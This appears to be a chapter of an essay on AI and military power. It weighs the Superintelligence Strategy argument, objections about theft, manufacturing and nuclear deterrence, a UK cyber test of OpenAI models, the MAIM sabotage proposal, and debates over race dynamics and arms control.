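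*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates how the lead could grow. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt chaired the US commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. In its example, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times a person's pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies day and night. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

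Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could, for example, destroy a rival's power and water systems by cyberattack but would still have to fear its nuclear missiles. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry those missiles, or shoot the missiles down after launch. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison is loose, since the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and brought smallpox with them. The argument also concerns superintelligence, and an AI that only matched people would have to improve itself, or run in enormous numbers, before it could give a country either advantage.

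### Theft, factories and countermeasures

Rivals might steal the AI before the first country's lead had time to grow. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines this and several other weak points in the argument. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, writes in it that AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power.

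If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that kept its model to itself for a year would gain ten years of research. If a rival stole the model after three months, the gain would be only two and a half years, though a rival with fewer chips would still progress more slowly. Rivals can also copy legally. In 2025 tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best ones, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions that these results do not predict whether such models will match the most recent advances.

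James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, objects that new weapons still have to come out of factories. An AI might have a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but engineers would have to set up production and officers would have to learn to use the swarm. Both jobs involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Suppose a weapon takes *D* years to design and *B* years to build in useful numbers, and AI makes the design work *s* times as fast. The total time is

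*T* = *D*/*s* + *B*

If *D* is four years and *B* is six, the weapon takes ten years without AI. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years, and even instant design would only cut it to six. AI could also shorten *B* by making factories more efficient, which Fearon thinks might be its most important military effect.

Rivals would use those years to prepare countermeasures. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But Rong and Hu, in their *PLA Daily* essay, expect autonomous swarms to favour the attacker.

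Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well could win a military campaign. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a victory would come close to fulfilling the PLA's hope of leaping ahead of the United States, and China's advantage would need to last only as long as the campaign.

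### What the UK's cyber test measured

For an attack that consists of software, *B* is close to zero, so the objection that manufacturing is slow does not apply. The UK AI Security Institute measured what AI can do in this kind of attack by testing the two Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers did not deliberately include a way in. Constantin (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and gives detailed results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

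| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A lead of only a few months separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into this network, from its successors, which always did. The attacks were also cheap. A thousand of them at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $168,000, far less than one cruise missile.

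The test did not measure whether a rival could respond, because the network had no defenders. Defenders might have noticed the intruder and disconnected the machines it was using. Besides the extra access from the setup error, the models had their safeguards switched off. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which that model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". A nuclear command network ought to be closer to the "Elite" level than a company's office network is.

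A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders may also struggle to use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

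Breaking into networks is also not enough to win a war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and Kyiv did not fall. An attacker with much better AI could hit far more networks at once, but its troops would still have to exploit the confusion before the defenders recovered.

### Nuclear weapons that survive

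Fearon thinks the argument fails completely against a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Such a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea could still do the same damage.

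The leader in AI could escape this danger only with a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Suppose the enemy has 150 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, so at least one launcher would probably survive. The attacker also could not be sure of the 99 per cent figure, because it could not rehearse the strike against the real targets.

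The enemy could also add decoys and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. It could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the other country or sending them under the sea. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, long before anyone had general AI. Some of these countermeasures would be dangerous, since the wrong people could get hold of a hidden bomb. But the countermeasures make it unlikely that general AI would become the ultimate deterrent Rong and Hu wondered about.

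Russian leaders worry about a strike that leaves them with too few missiles, even if it doesn't destroy them all. In December 2022 Putin said that the United States was developing the means for a "disarming strike" on an enemy's command centres. Puranen and Kukkola found that one of the main effects Russian authors expect from AI is on strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Better search software could expose the truck-mounted missiles that Russia keeps safe by moving them around. If an American attack destroyed 90 per cent of 150 launchers, and missile defences stopped 12 of the 15 remaining missiles, three would get through. Three nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the United States, but a Russian planner might doubt that the threat of them would deter an American president.

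Narrow AI is enough to raise this fear. A program like the tank finder could learn to spot missile trucks in radar images, another could pick submarines out of ocean noise, and ordinary scheduling software could assign a weapon to each target. None of these programs would have to understand politics or plan a campaign. Russia could therefore react years before general AI arrived, for instance by preparing to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack. That would leave its officers less time to recognise a false alarm.

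### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they think this prospect could deter countries from trying. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They oppose the 2024 call for an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could watch the project by satellite and attack it before it succeeded.

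Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to war:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages and spying on their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, or making its chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, or attacking a data centre's power supply through its computers |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power plant |
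| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, or threatening unrelated targets |

The threat deters only if a state can detect a dangerous project, disrupt it, and avoid a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for detection at first and inspections later. AI inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke an agreement, which would protect trade secrets. But spies may struggle to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from work on the next commercial chatbot, because governments have no agreed test.

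Disruption seems easier, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising overall, objects that sabotage would probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, supports this objection, since Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They expect a standoff to postpone superintelligence, and want states to use the time to agree on verification.

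Escalation is the most serious difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop better cyberattacks on AI projects, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. But leaders may not want to leave their most valuable computers exposed, and the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002.

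Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a country losing the race might welcome an exchange of sabotage, because the leader would lose more. Vulnerability under "mutual assured malfunction" is therefore much less mutual than in the nuclear case, where both sides would lose their cities. The leader could not deter sabotage by threatening the other country's weaker AI projects, and would have to threaten something worse. It might not even know whom to threaten, since a saboteur can hide.

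Not every rival would choose sabotage, either. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let American companies build general AI, then copy it and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would be self-defeating. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to the sabotage proposal. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

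### Whether to fear the race or the wait

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the main danger is the uncertain period before general AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another's progress. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin and Cuba. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. General AI might then make crises safer, for example by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade.

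Brundage sees the race itself as the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that AI companies once held some models back for many months before release, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can intervene. Another of his fears is that a government will attack because it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to stop working.

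Kreps's case depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see rivals' test results and roughly how much computing power they use, but a race gives governments reasons to hide this information, and she admits that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. Speed without openness would be dangerous on both her account and Brundage's. Rapid progress also makes intelligence about rivals go out of date sooner. An analyst who had judged the hacking ability of OpenAI's models by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly wrong a few months later.

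Kreps expects full general AI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expects a version that can do almost all computer-based work by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period will be short, but governments will have very little time to arrange the openness Kreps wants.

Ordinary arms control may not work for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see too many secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. This would be easier with a drone's targeting chip than with a general model that writes both military supply orders and school essays.

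Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is correct that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a leader who thought a rival was close to doing so might order an attack. Mitre and Predd's warning about instability also assumes that leaders could make this kind of mistake.
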